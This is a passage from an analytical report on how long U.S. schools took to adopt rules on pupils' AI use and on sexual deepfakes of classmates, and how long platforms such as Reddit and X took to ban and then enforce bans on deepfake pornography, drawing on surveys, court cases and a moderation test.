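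The principals' figures are harder to reconcile. An earlier RAND survey, *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, found that 18% of principals reported any policy or guidance in 2023–24. The share rose to 45% in a year and then appears to have stopped rising. Part of the reason may be that Campos and Singleton's sample includes private schools, which make up about 15% of the total after weighting. If, hypothetically, 45% of public schools and 25% of private ones had a policy, the overall figure would be 42%. That would explain the dip, but it would still mean no progress in public schools for a year, while CoSN's figures rose for every kind of policy except "other". The wording of the question probably matters more, because a principal whose district has sent round some advice could answer yes to a question about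 policies and no to one about written policies.

CoSN's figures also allow a rough estimate of how quickly districts adopt rules. Between the two surveys, the share of districts without any AI guidelines fell from 43% to 21%, equivalent to 51% of them acting within the year, or nearly 6% a month. The share without an academic integrity policy that covers AI fell from 68% to 54%, equivalent to about 21% of them acting within the year, or 1.9% a month. At that rate, half of all districts would have such a policy by about the middle of 2026, roughly three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The estimate assumes the same districts answered both surveys, and it may be too early if districts that answer a technology association's questionnaire act faster than average. Even so, districts in these surveys adopted AI rules on cheating at about a third of the rate at which they adopted AI guidelines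 in general.

A policy document is not enough to make a rule work in practice, and the surveys agree more closely on this point. Most of the teachers who told RAND they had an integrity policy called it limited rather than clear and comprehensive, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). Fewer than 17% of all teachers therefore had a clear policy more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Langreo's *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which most teachers lacked formal guidance, but the survey asked about their own use of AI, for tasks such as grading and tutoring. It is poor evidence about homework rules, though teachers without guidance on their own use are unlikely to be confident about their pupils' use.

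Student surveys come closest to measuring whether school rules reach students in practice. RAND surveyed students in December 2025 for *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026). Only about one in three middle and high school students said their school had a schoolwide rule on AI for homework, K-12 Dive reports. Some of the others may have had rules set by individual teachers, and some may have forgotten being told about a schoolwide rule. From May to December, the share of students using AI for homework rose from 49% to 63% in high schools and from 30% to 46% in middle schools.

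### Punishing pupils without an AI rule

Schools punished students over AI use before they had policies on it. In 2023–24, 18% of principals reported any guidance on AI, while 64% of teachers surveyed by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, knew of students at their school who had got into trouble or faced other negative consequences for using AI on an assignment or being accused of it. The two surveys asked different people, but many of those students must have attended schools with no policy on AI.

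One such punishment reached a federal court. In December 2023 a junior at Hingham High School in Massachusetts was working with a classmate on a history project about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Their draft script contained text generated by Grammarly's AI tool, including citations to books that do not exist. The school failed them on parts of the project, let them start again separately, and gave the junior a Saturday detention. His parents sued in 2024, arguing that the student handbook had no rule against AI and that using it was not plagiarism.

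In *Harris v. Adams*, decided in November 2024, a magistrate judge refused to order a school to clear a student's record while the case went on. The judge found it reasonable for the school to conclude that copying AI-generated text without disclosing it broke the general rules on academic honesty. The teacher's evidence was also stronger than a detector's score, because the document's revision history showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes in it, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours in theirs.

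The ruling supports dating the rule from the old handbook, which would mean Hingham had no lag, because the honesty clause was already in force when ChatGPT appeared. That support is limited, though. The boy's English class had received written expectations on AI that autumn, so he had seen a specific rule, just not in the handbook or from his history teacher. Courts also give schools wide latitude over discipline, and the ruling was preliminary. A general honesty clause is easy to apply to passages copied wholesale with invented sources, but it gives much less help when a pupil has asked a chatbot for an outline or had it correct the grammar.

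Most misuse never goes that far. Nearly half of the principals in Campos and Singleton's sample reported no disciplinary action over AI. The share reporting some action looks low beside CDT's 64%, but teachers handle many cases without telling the principal, and a sample that includes primary schools will have fewer disputes over essays.

### Which schools have done more about AI

Campos and Singleton studied why some schools support and govern AI use more than others. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they emailed the principals of about 73,000 public and private schools. Only 1,254 answered, fewer than 2%. To test whether the results were skewed toward principals more willing to answer, they had offered some randomly chosen principals a guaranteed payment of $5 to $20. The offer raised response rates by 35% to 47%, and the gaps between types of school looked the same among principals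 who received it. This is reassuring, although most principals who were offered money still didn't answer.

By June 2025, 90% of principals said that their teachers used AI and 64% said that staff had received some training. When Campos and Singleton asked the following winter, 58% still had no written policy. Nearly all existing policies covered academic honesty.

To compare schools, Campos and Singleton built an index of AI integration from seven components:

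- a written policy, scored 0 for none, 1 for a policy, and 2 for one that covers at least three of five listed topics
- whether the school encourages pupils to use AI within clear rules
- how early teachers took up AI, from four yearly dates
- how many of four administrative tasks the principal does with AI
- whether the principal expects extensive AI integration within three years
- whether the school has a licence for an AI tutoring product
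- staff training on AI, scored 0, 1 or 2, with the top score for training that the principal thought effective

They put each component on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, averaged the seven, and rescaled the result to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the average school.

Only the first component, weighted at one-seventh, records whether a school has a rule. The other six mostly reward enthusiasm for AI. A school with New York's September policy would probably get full marks for its written rule but none for encouraging pupils to use AI or having a tutoring licence. It would look poorly integrated despite having one of the strictest rules in the country. A high score therefore indicates that a school has adopted AI, but does not show that it made rules quickly.

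| Factor | Association with the index |
|---|---|
| Principal believes AI has improved learning | About 0.5 higher |
| School spent federal pandemic relief on AI | About 0.25 higher |
| Principal credits teachers who champion AI | About 0.2 higher |
| At least $5,000 free for AI, and authority to buy software | Higher |
| Barriers the principal names, such as cost or pupil misuse | Little or none |
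| District spending per pupil, total or administrative | Little or none |

Principals' beliefs are by far the strongest predictor, but the direction of causation is uncertain. A principal who uses AI for every administrative task and expects much more of it personally raises three or four of the components, and is also likely to think well of its results. A school that has invested in tutoring software has more chance to see an improvement, real or imagined. The finding on champions is uncertain for a similar reason, because principals were asked what had enabled AI adoption, and those at schools with little adoption had less to credit.

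Principals readily name costs, teachers' lack of skill, misuse by pupils and restrictive policies as obstacles, but those who name them score about the same as those who don't. Campos and Singleton conclude that removing the stated obstacles may not be enough to move schools. Obstacles may also matter more than this result suggests, because the schools trying hardest could run into more of them, which would hide the effect. Either way, asking principals what is holding them back seems a poor way to predict who will act. Flexible funding is a better predictor than total funding, which makes sense if the difficulty is finding a few thousand dollars that nobody has already committed.

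### District size and the disadvantage gap

Schools with more pupils from poor families score lower on the index. A school one standard deviation more disadvantaged scores 0.07 to 0.11 lower, depending on the measure of disadvantage. The difference is small but appears with every measure, including test scores and neighbourhood income. RAND's 2023–24 survey, which covered only guidance, found a wider gap, with 25% of principals in the lowest-poverty schools reporting some guidance, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools.

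None of the factors that principals reported explains the gap. For a factor to explain a gap it must do two things: raise the score, and be more common in one group of schools than the other. Roughly, its contribution is

contribution = effect on the score × difference between the groups

Teacher champions add about 0.2. If 50% of richer schools and 40% of poorer ones had them (invented figures), champions would account for 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the gap. If both groups had the same share, champions would account for none of it, however much they helped. The gap hardly changed when Campos and Singleton added beliefs, leadership, budgets and barriers to the model.

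Controlling for district size shrank the gap from about 0.11 to about 0.07, or by 36%, and adding the district's spending made little further difference. Size probably matters because writing a policy or designing a training course takes about as much work for three schools as for three hundred. A large district can spread that work across more schools and employ someone to do it. The university data suggested something similar about central offices. Charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) scored 0.23 to 0.33 below ordinary public schools, and private schools scored 0.39 to 0.44 below. Both have more freedom to act but usually have no district office to support them. Some may also not want more AI, which this index counts as falling behind.

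New York and Los Angeles, the two largest districts in the country, took 45 months to adopt a binding restriction despite the advantages of their size. Size may help a district produce a policy but also attract organised opposition to it, as New York's 6,500 comments suggest. Two cases cannot overturn a national pattern, but they are a reason not to forecast from size alone, particularly once AI in classrooms has become a political issue.

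### Waiting for the state

Smaller districts often wait for a larger authority to write the rules. Langreo reports that Streator Township High School in Illinois had no formal guidance in May 2026 because its leaders were waiting for the state, and perhaps the federal government, to act and did not want to write a full policy only to redo it. A technology coach in Virginia told Education Week that many schools feared "doing it 'wrong'" or setting a precedent they would have to revise. New York's experience gives that fear some basis, but a school that waits can wait a long time. Most state education departments had published guidance by May 2026, but Illinois's had not. Christopher Doss of RAND told Route Fifty that "there's nothing binding about" such documents.

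A 2025 Ohio law requires, rather than advises, every school district to adopt a policy on AI use by 1 July 2026. It also required the state education department to produce an optional model policy by the end of 2025. Ohio was reportedly the first state to do this, according to Route Fifty. By May 2026 at least seven states had similar laws, according to Langreo. Ohio's deadline falls 1,309 days after ChatGPT's release and 99 days after New York's draft.

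A mandate should produce a rush of adoptions just before the deadline, including from districts that might otherwise never have acted. Their lags will then mostly reflect the legislature's speed rather than their own. Formal compliance also takes little effort, since a board can adopt the model policy unchanged. Some Ohio districts probably still missed the deadline, just as some courses at St. John Fisher initially lacked the required AI statement. Districts that met it still have to get the policy to their teachers and pupils, and the legal deadline does not measure how long that takes.

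In CoSN's survey, majorities of district technology leaders wanted non-binding state guidance in each of seven areas, from teaching tools to student safety, and no more than 18% wanted a formal requirement in any of them. One reason was the fear of unfunded mandates, requirements that come without the money to carry them out. That objection has some force for training and checking software, but much less for a homework rule. Small districts can copy one from their state at almost no cost, yet many had still not acted more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

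## Schools and sexual deepfakes of classmates

School rules against sexual deepfakes seem to have spread even more slowly than rules on using AI for homework. ChatGPT became available to every school district on the same day, and teachers soon saw its effects in the essays they marked. Deepfakes instead appeared at one school at a time, through phones and group chats that a district's web filter does not cover, so schools that had not had a case could treat them as a problem for other schools.

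### The first cases in schools

In September 2023, more than 20 girls aged 11 to 17 in south-western Spain came forward after finding fake nudes of themselves online, according to 1News' *AI-generated nude images spread at Spain school, parents outraged* (2023). Business Insider reported that the images had spread in at least four of the five middle schools in the small town of Almendralejo. It said they came from Clothoff, an app that offered to undress a girl for free. On 25 September, a prosecutor who had received complaints from about 20 families announced an inquiry into whether the pictures were a crime, according to Reuters' *Spanish prosecutor to probe AI-generated images of naked minors* (2023).

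A month later, tenth-grade girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey told administrators that boys in their class were circulating fake nudes of them. The school's first response was quick but clumsy. It opened an investigation, called the police and offered counselling, and the principal emailed parents the same week. But one of the girls said that staff took some boys aside quietly while summoning the victims by name over the intercom (Singer, 2024, *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools*). Her mother said the school suspended the accused boy for a day or two. Five months later, families complained that the district had done little to update its policies.

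Neither town was necessarily the first to have a case. According to a lawsuit, the Westfield boy began collecting photos in the summer of 2023, and *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) dates the earliest reported American school cases to mid-2023. September 2023, when the Spanish case became international news, is a workable date for when the harm emerged, but response times measured from it are probably a few months too short.

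Cases were still appearing three years later. In July 2026 a 14-year-old in Logroño, in northern Spain, came under investigation over fake pornographic images of nine classmates, according to the OECD's *14-Year-Old Investigated for Creating and Sharing AI-Generated Pornographic Deepfakes of Classmates* (2026). That October two young women sued a Utah school district over its handling of real and fake nude photos. They allege that the principal told one of them and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026).

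### How many schools have had a case

The map of 88 cases that Indicator made with *Wired* undercounts victims, partly because many of the news articles behind it gave no number. Surveys suggest a much larger problem. In the summer of 2024 the advocacy group CDT surveyed 1,316 American public high school students and 1,006 teachers of grades 6 to 12. The resulting report, *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024), found that 15% of the students and 11% of the teachers had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school during the 2023–24 school year.

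CDT converts the 15% into 2.3 million students who had heard of a case, but a whole year group can know about a single picture. If what the students had heard was true, at least 15% of them attended a school with a case. Even at 1,500 students per school, a high estimate, that would be about 1,500 American high schools in one year, compared with 88 cases worldwide on the map.

Hearsay probably makes the survey figure too high, and the map certainly leaves out cases that were kept secret. Some of Pfefferkorn's interviewees, who included police officers and child-safety groups, had never heard of a problem in schools, while others thought it was common. She suspects that the actual prevalence is somewhere in between and that schools may be handling many cases quietly.

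Later numbers are less useful. Route Fifty's *AI has hit schools ‘like a ton of bricks,’ report says* (2025) covers a survey by Keeper Security, a software company, in which nearly 30% of schools reported that students had made "deepfakes and other harmful content", a category much broader than nudes. PBS reported that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's tip line received 4,700 reports of AI-generated abuse images in 2023 and 440,000 in the first half of 2025, but those reports are not limited to schools. In July 2026 Education Week was still quoting CDT's two-year-old figures.

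### Do schools act only after an incident?

In CDT's survey, 54% of teachers who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school said the school had given them policies and procedures for dealing with such images, compared with 25% of other teachers. Of those who had heard of one, 80% said their school had addressed the threat in some way, compared with 38% of the others. Laird and colleagues conclude that schools make policy when an incident happens, "but not before".

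Only about 110 of the 1,006 teachers had heard of an incident, so the 54% figure could be off by about nine points either way, but chance alone cannot explain the 29-point gap. Each teacher answered once, about a whole school year, so the survey does not show whether the policy or the incident came first.

| Per 1,000 teachers | Had been given a policy | Had not, or were unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
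| Had heard of an incident | 59 | 51 | 110 |
| Had not heard of one | 223 | 667 | 890 |
| All | 282 | 718 | 1,000 |

Of the 282 teachers whose schools had a policy, 223 (79%) knew of no incident at their school that year. Some schools must therefore have acted before any incident, unless a great many incidents escaped the teachers' notice or happened in earlier years.

In the table, about 21% of teachers with a policy had heard of an incident (59 of 282), compared with 7% of those without one (51 of 718). Perhaps the policy came first, since a school that tells staff whom to alert will receive more reports, and its teachers will hear of cases that go unnoticed elsewhere.

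This probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it. If incidents were equally common in both groups of schools and a policy only made teachers better informed, teachers with a policy would have heard of incidents more often than students in general (21% against 15%), although students usually know more than staff about what is on their classmates' phones. A third explanation is school size. A large school has more students who might make a deepfake and is also more likely to have someone whose job is to write policies, which would produce a gap even if neither incidents nor policies caused the other.

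Individual districts are better evidence of whether rules followed incidents, because their dates are known. In Radnor, Pennsylvania, freshman girls learned in December 2025 that a classmate had made sexual videos of them, and the school board banned such uses of AI on 21 April 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Radnor school district has banned ‘nonconsensual use of generative AI’*, 2026). In Goffstown, New Hampshire, parents said in November 2025 that middle school students had used AI to make nudes of three girls (*N.H. middle schoolers used AI to create nudes of classmates, parents say*, 2025). The school board then waived its usual procedures so that a ban could take effect at once (Rewind 94.1, *Goffstown school district adopts new AI policy*).

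| District | Local case | What the district did about its rules | Lag from local case to formal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westfield, New Jersey | October 2023 | No update by March 2024, families said | Over 5 months |
| Hingham, Massachusetts | January 2025 | No deepfake rule by April 2026 | Over 14 months |
| Goffstown, New Hampshire | November 2025 | Emergency ban | Date of ban unknown |
| Radnor, Pennsylvania | December 2025 | Ban on 21 April 2026 | About 4½ months |

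An incident evidently does not guarantee a rule, though it does lead to one sooner in some places. Goffstown's waiver shows that a board's calendar is less of an obstacle than boards tend to suggest. But even Radnor took 31 months, counting from September 2023.

A school can also punish students without a new rule. In February 2024, administrators at a middle school in Beverly Hills, California, found that boys had made explicit images of classmates. Two weeks later, Singer reports, the school board approved five expulsions, apparently under the existing code.

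### Hingham and the Massachusetts guidance

Before Massachusetts had school rules on sexual deepfakes, legislation signed in 2024 made it a crime to create, possess or share explicit images of under-18s, real or AI-generated. In January 2025 the parents of a girl at Hingham Middle School learned that a student had made AI nudes of her and another girl. Her mother, Megan Mancini, complained to the district under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. She also told the police, but did not press charges because she doubted much would come of it.

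The student had admitted in a text message shared with police that he made the image, and had named the website he used. In April the district nevertheless found "insufficient evidence to conclude it occurred in the District's schools" (Treffeisen, 2025, *Hingham mother speaks out over nude deepfake shared of her daughter*). The district wrote in its own notice that the girl had learned of the picture in a hallway between classes. The superintendent rejected an appeal on 4 June, and the boy received no punishment. *Hingham family files Title IX complaint after student creates deepfake image* (Boston 25 News) puts the investigation at about four and a half months, which fits the June rejection better than the April finding.

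In *Harris v. Adams*, the history-project case, a general honesty clause was enough for the same district because the student had handed the work to his teacher. The deepfake case failed because of where the conduct took place. A new clause naming deepfakes would not by itself have changed that finding, though a rule against showing such images at school might have.

On 19 May 2025, while the appeal was pending, Hingham's school committee approved an AI policy based on model language from the state association of school committees. The policy covered digital fluency, academic integrity and the protection of student data, according to Meyer (2025) in *School committee approves Artificial Intelligence policy*. Almost a year later, Mancini (2026) wrote in *Hingham*, an opinion piece for the local paper, that the committee had confirmed making no policy changes specific to deepfakes since the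 incident. Hingham would still have been counted as having an AI policy in a survey that asked only whether one existed.

Other Massachusetts districts were no further ahead. The Boston Globe looked at 113 district policies posted on the association's website and found that nine covered AI-generated sexual harassment, and only five of those mentioned discipline, according to Rock 92.9's *Massachusetts Education Officials Issue Deepfake Guidance* (2026). Nine adoptions in about 30 months means that just under 0.3% of the districts without a rule adopted one each month, roughly a seventh of the rate at which districts in CoSN's surveys added AI to their academic integrity rules. At that rate, half the districts would have a deepfake rule after about two decades.

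This is not a forecast, because it assumes that nothing would ever push the districts to move faster. The count also leaves out districts whose general harassment rules might cover deepfakes, and handbooks may contain language that posted policies lack. Still, the count shows how little had changed without pressure from the state.

Mancini's article appeared on 2 April 2026, the Globe reported on Hingham the following week, and the state education department issued guidance to every district on 15 April, 13 days after Mancini's article. *Governor Healey Provides Guidance to Schools to Investigate Deepfake Images and Videos* (2026), from the Massachusetts governor's office, describes the guidance as a reminder of existing duties. Under state anti-bullying and anti-discrimination law and Title IX, schools must investigate promptly, stop the conduct, and protect the students affected. The guidance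 also covers when staff must report abuse to the authorities.

Even if those duties existed all along, an old rule covers a new harm only if officials apply it to the right cases. Hingham is the best argument against the view that Massachusetts schools had a formal rule from the start and therefore no lag. Its officials spent months applying the general rules, and a student who had confessed faced no consequence.

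Some districts have since updated their rules. Westford's school committee approved a handbook with language on deepfakes in May 2026, according to WestfordCAT's *School Committee approves handbook updates for FY27* (2026). Committees commonly revise handbooks in spring, so the guidance may have had little influence on the change.

### The Illinois deadline

Illinois addressed deepfakes more directly. In July 2025, 22 months after the Almendralejo case, it passed a law that defines making or spreading AI deepfakes of people as a form of cyberbullying. Schools had until 1 July 2026 to update their cyberbullying policies, which was also Ohio's deadline for general AI policies. For *How One State’s Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes*, Banerji (2026) interviewed principals who had handled the requirement in opposite ways.

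Daniel Krause, principal of Willowbrook High School, added the terms "artificial intelligence", "deepfakes" and "likeness" to his school's policy so that no one could argue that the cyberbullying rules did not apply. He had begun the work with other leaders in his district before the law passed, so the mandate does not fully explain the change. Arwen Lyp, principal of Downers Grove South High School, kept the existing wording because she thought "cyberbullying" already covered the new offence.

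Lyp's reading is stronger than it would have been a year earlier. Once state law counts deepfakes as cyberbullying, a school rule against cyberbullying arguably covers them without any edit. A lawyer who knows the statute could follow that reading, but a 14-year-old reading the handbook or a parent disputing a suspension sees only the old text. Krause's version leaves less to argue about and adds only a few words. The unchanged policy is also harder to defend as a response to a law that required schools to update, unless the school explains the new meaning to students.

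In a count of documents, Krause's school would have a new formal rule and Lyp's would have none, though both schools claim to prohibit the same thing.

A mandate also reaches districts that have noticed the problem but put it off. Without a deadline, they can postpone a rule for a long time. In Naperville, a Chicago suburb, a board member raised AI in May 2024 while the school board was revising its policies on bullying and student discipline. The board adopted the revisions for the coming year and left AI for a possible later round, according to NCTV17's *AI concerns linger in Naperville District 203 as student behavior policies refreshed* (2024).

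### Why schools do not prepare

Pfefferkorn's brief summarises a Stanford study that examined why schools don't act earlier. Between June 2024 and February 2025, she and her colleagues interviewed 52 people, and used public records requests to get documents from four districts in California, New Jersey, Texas and Washington about incidents at five schools. They concluded that most schools were not warning students about nudify apps or training staff to respond, and that schools often taught about online exploitation only after an incident.

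The study's evidence on motives is mostly second-hand. The interviewees included eight groups that run online training for schools but only one teacher, and the researchers could not get an interview with any school leader. They found the five schools through news reports, so the documents describe cases that went badly or publicly enough to make the news. With those limits, the brief points to several obstacles.

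One objection to warning students is that an assembly might lead some of them to try the apps, and Pfefferkorn regards the question as open. An autumn 2024 survey of 1,200 young people by Thorn, a child-safety group, weakens this objection. Among those who had made deepfakes of others, 71% said they had found the tools on social media and 53% through a search engine, Education Week reported. The makers were presumably a small part of the sample, so the percentages are rough, but students seem to find these apps without a school's help.

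Another obstacle is uncertainty about the law. In most American states, school staff must report suspected child sexual abuse, which includes using a child to produce sexual images. A nudify app makes such images from an ordinary photo, without the child taking part, so staff may not know whether the duty applies. At Issaquah High School near Seattle in 2023, a detective asked an assistant principal why the school had not reported such images, and she asked what she was supposed to report. The detective told her that the law required a report, but the district later said that its lawyers disagreed.

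Some interviewees suspected that schools simply wanted to keep the matter quiet. Outsiders can't easily test this, and privacy rules give schools a legitimate reason to say little. The same rules make it hard for researchers to compare how schools treat victims and offenders.

Pfefferkorn recommends that states clarify the reporting duty and define deepfake nudes as bullying, because nearly every state already requires schools to have a bullying policy. Illinois passed its law the month her brief appeared. Treating deepfake nudes as bullying gives schools a familiar procedure, but it does not give victims everything they need.

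### What a policy needs besides punishment

Krause's additions defined the offence and its legal consequences. CDT's model policy on intimate images, as Kristin Woelfel of CDT outlined it to Banerji, has five parts:

- what a deepfake is and how people make one
- the consequences, including a possible felony charge
- how to report an image, and to which adults
- support for students and teachers whose likeness somebody has used
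- public resources, such as support networks and services that help to remove images

Schools have done best at disciplining the students responsible. In CDT's survey, 71% of teachers who knew of a deepfake case said their school had referred a student to the police, expelled one or imposed a long suspension. Only 3% said there were no consequences. The Hingham and Westfield cases seem to conflict with these results, but news reports probably overstate how often schools fail to act, because families who feel that a school did nothing are more likely to go to the press. The survey may overstate how severely schools respond, since teachers could report only on students the school had caught.

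Support for victims is much rarer. No more than 8% of teachers said their school offered victims resources for reporting an image to the police or getting it taken down, while more than three-quarters of parents thought each of these important. Only 13% of teachers said their training covered whom to tell if a student received such an image. A school can therefore have a rule with heavy penalties while victims there don't know whom to go to for help.

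Most of what schools still lack is ordinary administrative procedure. Banerji (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*, describes a suburban Chicago high school, Buffalo Grove, where one associate principal takes every report and can act on it quickly. Under other protocols, staff and students are told not to save or forward the image. The principal, Jeff Wardle, also holds "reentry meetings", in which a suspended student and the person harmed talk before they share a classroom again. Federal law now makes it easier to request removal by giving platforms 48 hours to act on a verified request, but students have to know they have this right.

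There is less agreement on how severely to punish offenders. Stanford's interviewees split between those who wanted criminal charges and those who preferred counselling, education or a change of school, and Pfefferkorn is sceptical of treating children like adult offenders. Parents in CDT's survey most often wanted the school to teach the offender about the harm, even after a second offence, while students favoured harsher responses. Neither preference is evidence of what prevents repeat offences, and Pfefferkorn lists the effectiveness of training among the questions still to be researched.

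A policy should also say how the school will treat what victims do in response to the images. In Thibodaux, Louisiana, an investigation in 2025 found AI nudes of eight middle school girls and two adults. The school expelled one of the girls, aged 13, after a fight (Fortune, 2025). A contributor to CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news site, argues that school protocols should protect victims from discipline for images they did not create, preserve evidence immediately and start removing the images at once. That protection from discipline would not have settled the Louisiana case, because the school punished the girl for her response to the images.

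Conduct away from school, the issue that defeated the complaint in Hingham, is the hardest to write rules for. Radnor's ban classes nonconsensual sexual deepfakes as sexual harassment, but the harassment policy covers conduct in the district's "education program or activity", and the board left examples of its authority over off-campus bullying to later regulations. Parents of the victims objected that images made at home cause harm in school every day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on 5 May, two weeks after the ban, administrators presented regulations that widened the prohibited content to include "demeaning" material and addressed who should be present when staff interview a student. Five months after the girls first heard about the videos, the district was still looking for outside help on how to support victims.

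## Platforms' own bans on sexual deepfakes

Discord, Twitter, Reddit and other large websites banned sexual deepfakes in early 2018, within two months of the first press report and without any law requiring it. That was more than five years before the pictures from Almendralejo made international news. Enforcing the bans took far longer. When researchers tested X (formerly Twitter) in 2024, it left up every fake nude they reported under its rule on nonconsensual nudity.

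### From a Reddit forum to the first bans

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit member who posted his first videos in late 2017. He used machine learning to put the faces of celebrities such as Gal Gadot onto the bodies of porn performers, and shared the results in the forum r/CelebFakes. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, tracked him down and published the first in-depth article in December. Journalism Design's *Deepfakes Chronologie* dates the article to 11 December, which is probably right, since The Next Web (2017) covered the clips the next day.

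By mid-January 2018, according to Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*, forum members had built a user-friendly program called FakeApp, and many more people began making the videos. The first documented case dates from December 2017, but it became practical for ordinary people to make the videos about a month later. Accounts differ on when the main forum, r/deepfakes, opened. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates it to 2 November 2017, while Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reports that fans started it in the weeks after Motherboard found the user it was named after.

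Discord, a chat service, acted first. On 26 January it closed a group that was sharing the videos, citing its rule against revenge porn, reportedly after Business Insider contacted it, according to Sophos News (2018). The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018) reported that Gfycat, which hosted many of the clips, was deleting them by the end of the month. Pornhub announced its ban on 6 February, according to The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018), and Twitter followed within a day or so. Reddit closed r/deepfakes, which had nearly 90,000 subscribers, at about 1 p.m. Eastern time on 7 February.

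| Platform | Date in 2018 | Basis for the ban | Days since 11 December 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 26 January | Existing rule against revenge porn | 46 |
| Gfycat | By 31 January | General terms on objectionable content | 51 at most |
| Pornhub | 6 February | Promise to remove clips brought to its attention | 57 |
| Twitter | 6 or 7 February | Existing rule on intimate media | 57 or 58 |
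| Reddit | 7 February | Reworded rule on involuntary pornography | 58 |

Each figure would be 39 days longer if counted from 2 November, while starting from FakeApp's appearance would cut Reddit's lag to about three weeks. The table leaves out sites that did nothing. Vice names Sendvid and Imgur as other hosts of the clips but does not list them among the sites that had announced bans.

Members of r/CelebFakes had for years been sharing Photoshopped pictures of celebrities' faces on porn performers' bodies, and Reddit closed that forum only under its February rule. Reddit's lag is therefore years long if measured from the first of those pictures. The 58 days measure how long Reddit took to respond after AI had made the practice easier and reporters had made it widely known.

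### Why the bans took only weeks

Most of the platforms already had a rule they could apply. Twitter had banned revenge porn by March 2015 (Rayman, 2015, *Twitter bans 'revenge porn'*). By 2018 its policy covered intimate media "produced or distributed" without the subject's consent, and the company said that deepfakes "fall solidly" within it, according to BBC News' *Deepfake pornographic videos banned by Twitter*. Reddit split its single rule on involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors into two, and added to the involuntary pornography rule that the ban included "depictions that have been faked", as quoted in The Mary Sue's *Our AI-generated dystopia*. Naked Security's *Deepfake porn videos banned by Reddit, Twitter, Pornhub* describes this as a clarification of the existing ban.

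Arguably, then, Twitter and Discord had no lag in their formal rules. They spent the 46 to 58 days noticing the problem and deciding to apply their existing rules to it. Hingham's school officials also had an old harassment policy, but they took months over one complaint and then found that the policy did not cover it.

Platforms could also decide without waiting for a committee. Twitter suspended an account called @mydeepfakes within hours of Vice asking about it. Discord, Gfycat and Pornhub each announced their position within hours of first hearing about the practice. Reddit left Motherboard's requests for comment unanswered for 12 days. It presumably could have decided as quickly, but a ban would have meant losing a large, busy community, whereas Discord had only one group to close.

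Reddit seems to have acted partly because other platforms had. The Week's *Deepfakes* cites the BBC's report that Reddit was "under growing pressure to act" after Twitter, Gfycat and Pornhub introduced their bans. Press attention is the best-documented cause, since Discord and Twitter each acted shortly after a journalist's question. Reddit and Twitter may also have felt pressure from the advertisers they depended on, but this is a guess, because Vice's reports on the two bans mention only reporters' questions and other sites' decisions.

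The bans had gaps from the start. Reddit said it would rely on reports from the people depicted, who first had to find the videos. It left up r/FakeApp and other forums that hosted no pornography, and members of r/deepfakes were already setting up elsewhere. MrDeepFakes, a popular forum for people who make such videos, stayed online until May 2025, according to *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026).

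### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X suspended the account that shared it. X deleted copies and blocked searches for her name for about two days.

X already banned sexualised deepfakes when the images spread, and it did not change the text of its policy in the months that followed. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found later that year that X had last updated the policy in December 2021. The policy called for the immediate and permanent suspension of anyone who first posted such images. The publicity did not produce a new rule at X, as focusing events are usually credited with doing, but it led X to enforce the existing one harder for a few days and for one very famous woman. The images also changed the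 debate in Congress, which had the power to make removal compulsory.

### Testing what happens to reported images

Li and colleagues tested how the same rule worked for an unknown person. They used AI to make nude images of five fictional women, and checked the faces against facial-recognition and reverse-image services to make sure they resembled nobody real. Ten new X accounts each posted all five images, for a total of 50 posts. Accounts in the women's names then reported 25 posts as nonconsensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringement, using nearly the same words. The researchers monitored each post for 21 days after reporting it.

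| | Reported as nonconsensual nudity | Reported as copyright infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed within 21 days | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Time to removal | None removed | 13 to 25 hours, average 20 |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The 25 reports in each group were not independent tests. X handled the copyright reports in batches and removed all the pictures of one woman within minutes of each other. If it made only about five separate decisions on the nudity reports, a true removal rate as high as 45% could still produce five refusals about one time in twenty. The evidence that the two routes differ is much stronger. Even with only five decisions in each group, a complete split would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

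Some features of the test may have made X look worse than it is. The posts averaged eight views over three weeks, and a moderation team that ranks reports by reach would put them last. But most real victims are not well known either, and a fake nude seen by only eight people can do great harm if they are the victim's classmates. X's form for reporting nonconsensual nudity also asks for official identification, which may have counted against the test's invented women. All five women looked white and young, so the test cannot show how X treats anyone else.

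Copyright is a poor substitute for a working nudity rule. A person can normally claim copyright only in a picture she took herself. X also passes the claimant's full name, email address and street address to the account that posted the image, which is dangerous if the poster is a stalker or a former partner. In the researchers' tests, reporting one copy of an image did not lead X to remove identical copies, so a victim would have to find and report each one.

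Twitter said in February 2018 that its rule covered deepfakes. About six years later, nobody who relied on that rule in this test got an image removed. For ordinary victims on X, the lag before the rule worked in practice was therefore at least six years.

### Meta and the word "photoshop"

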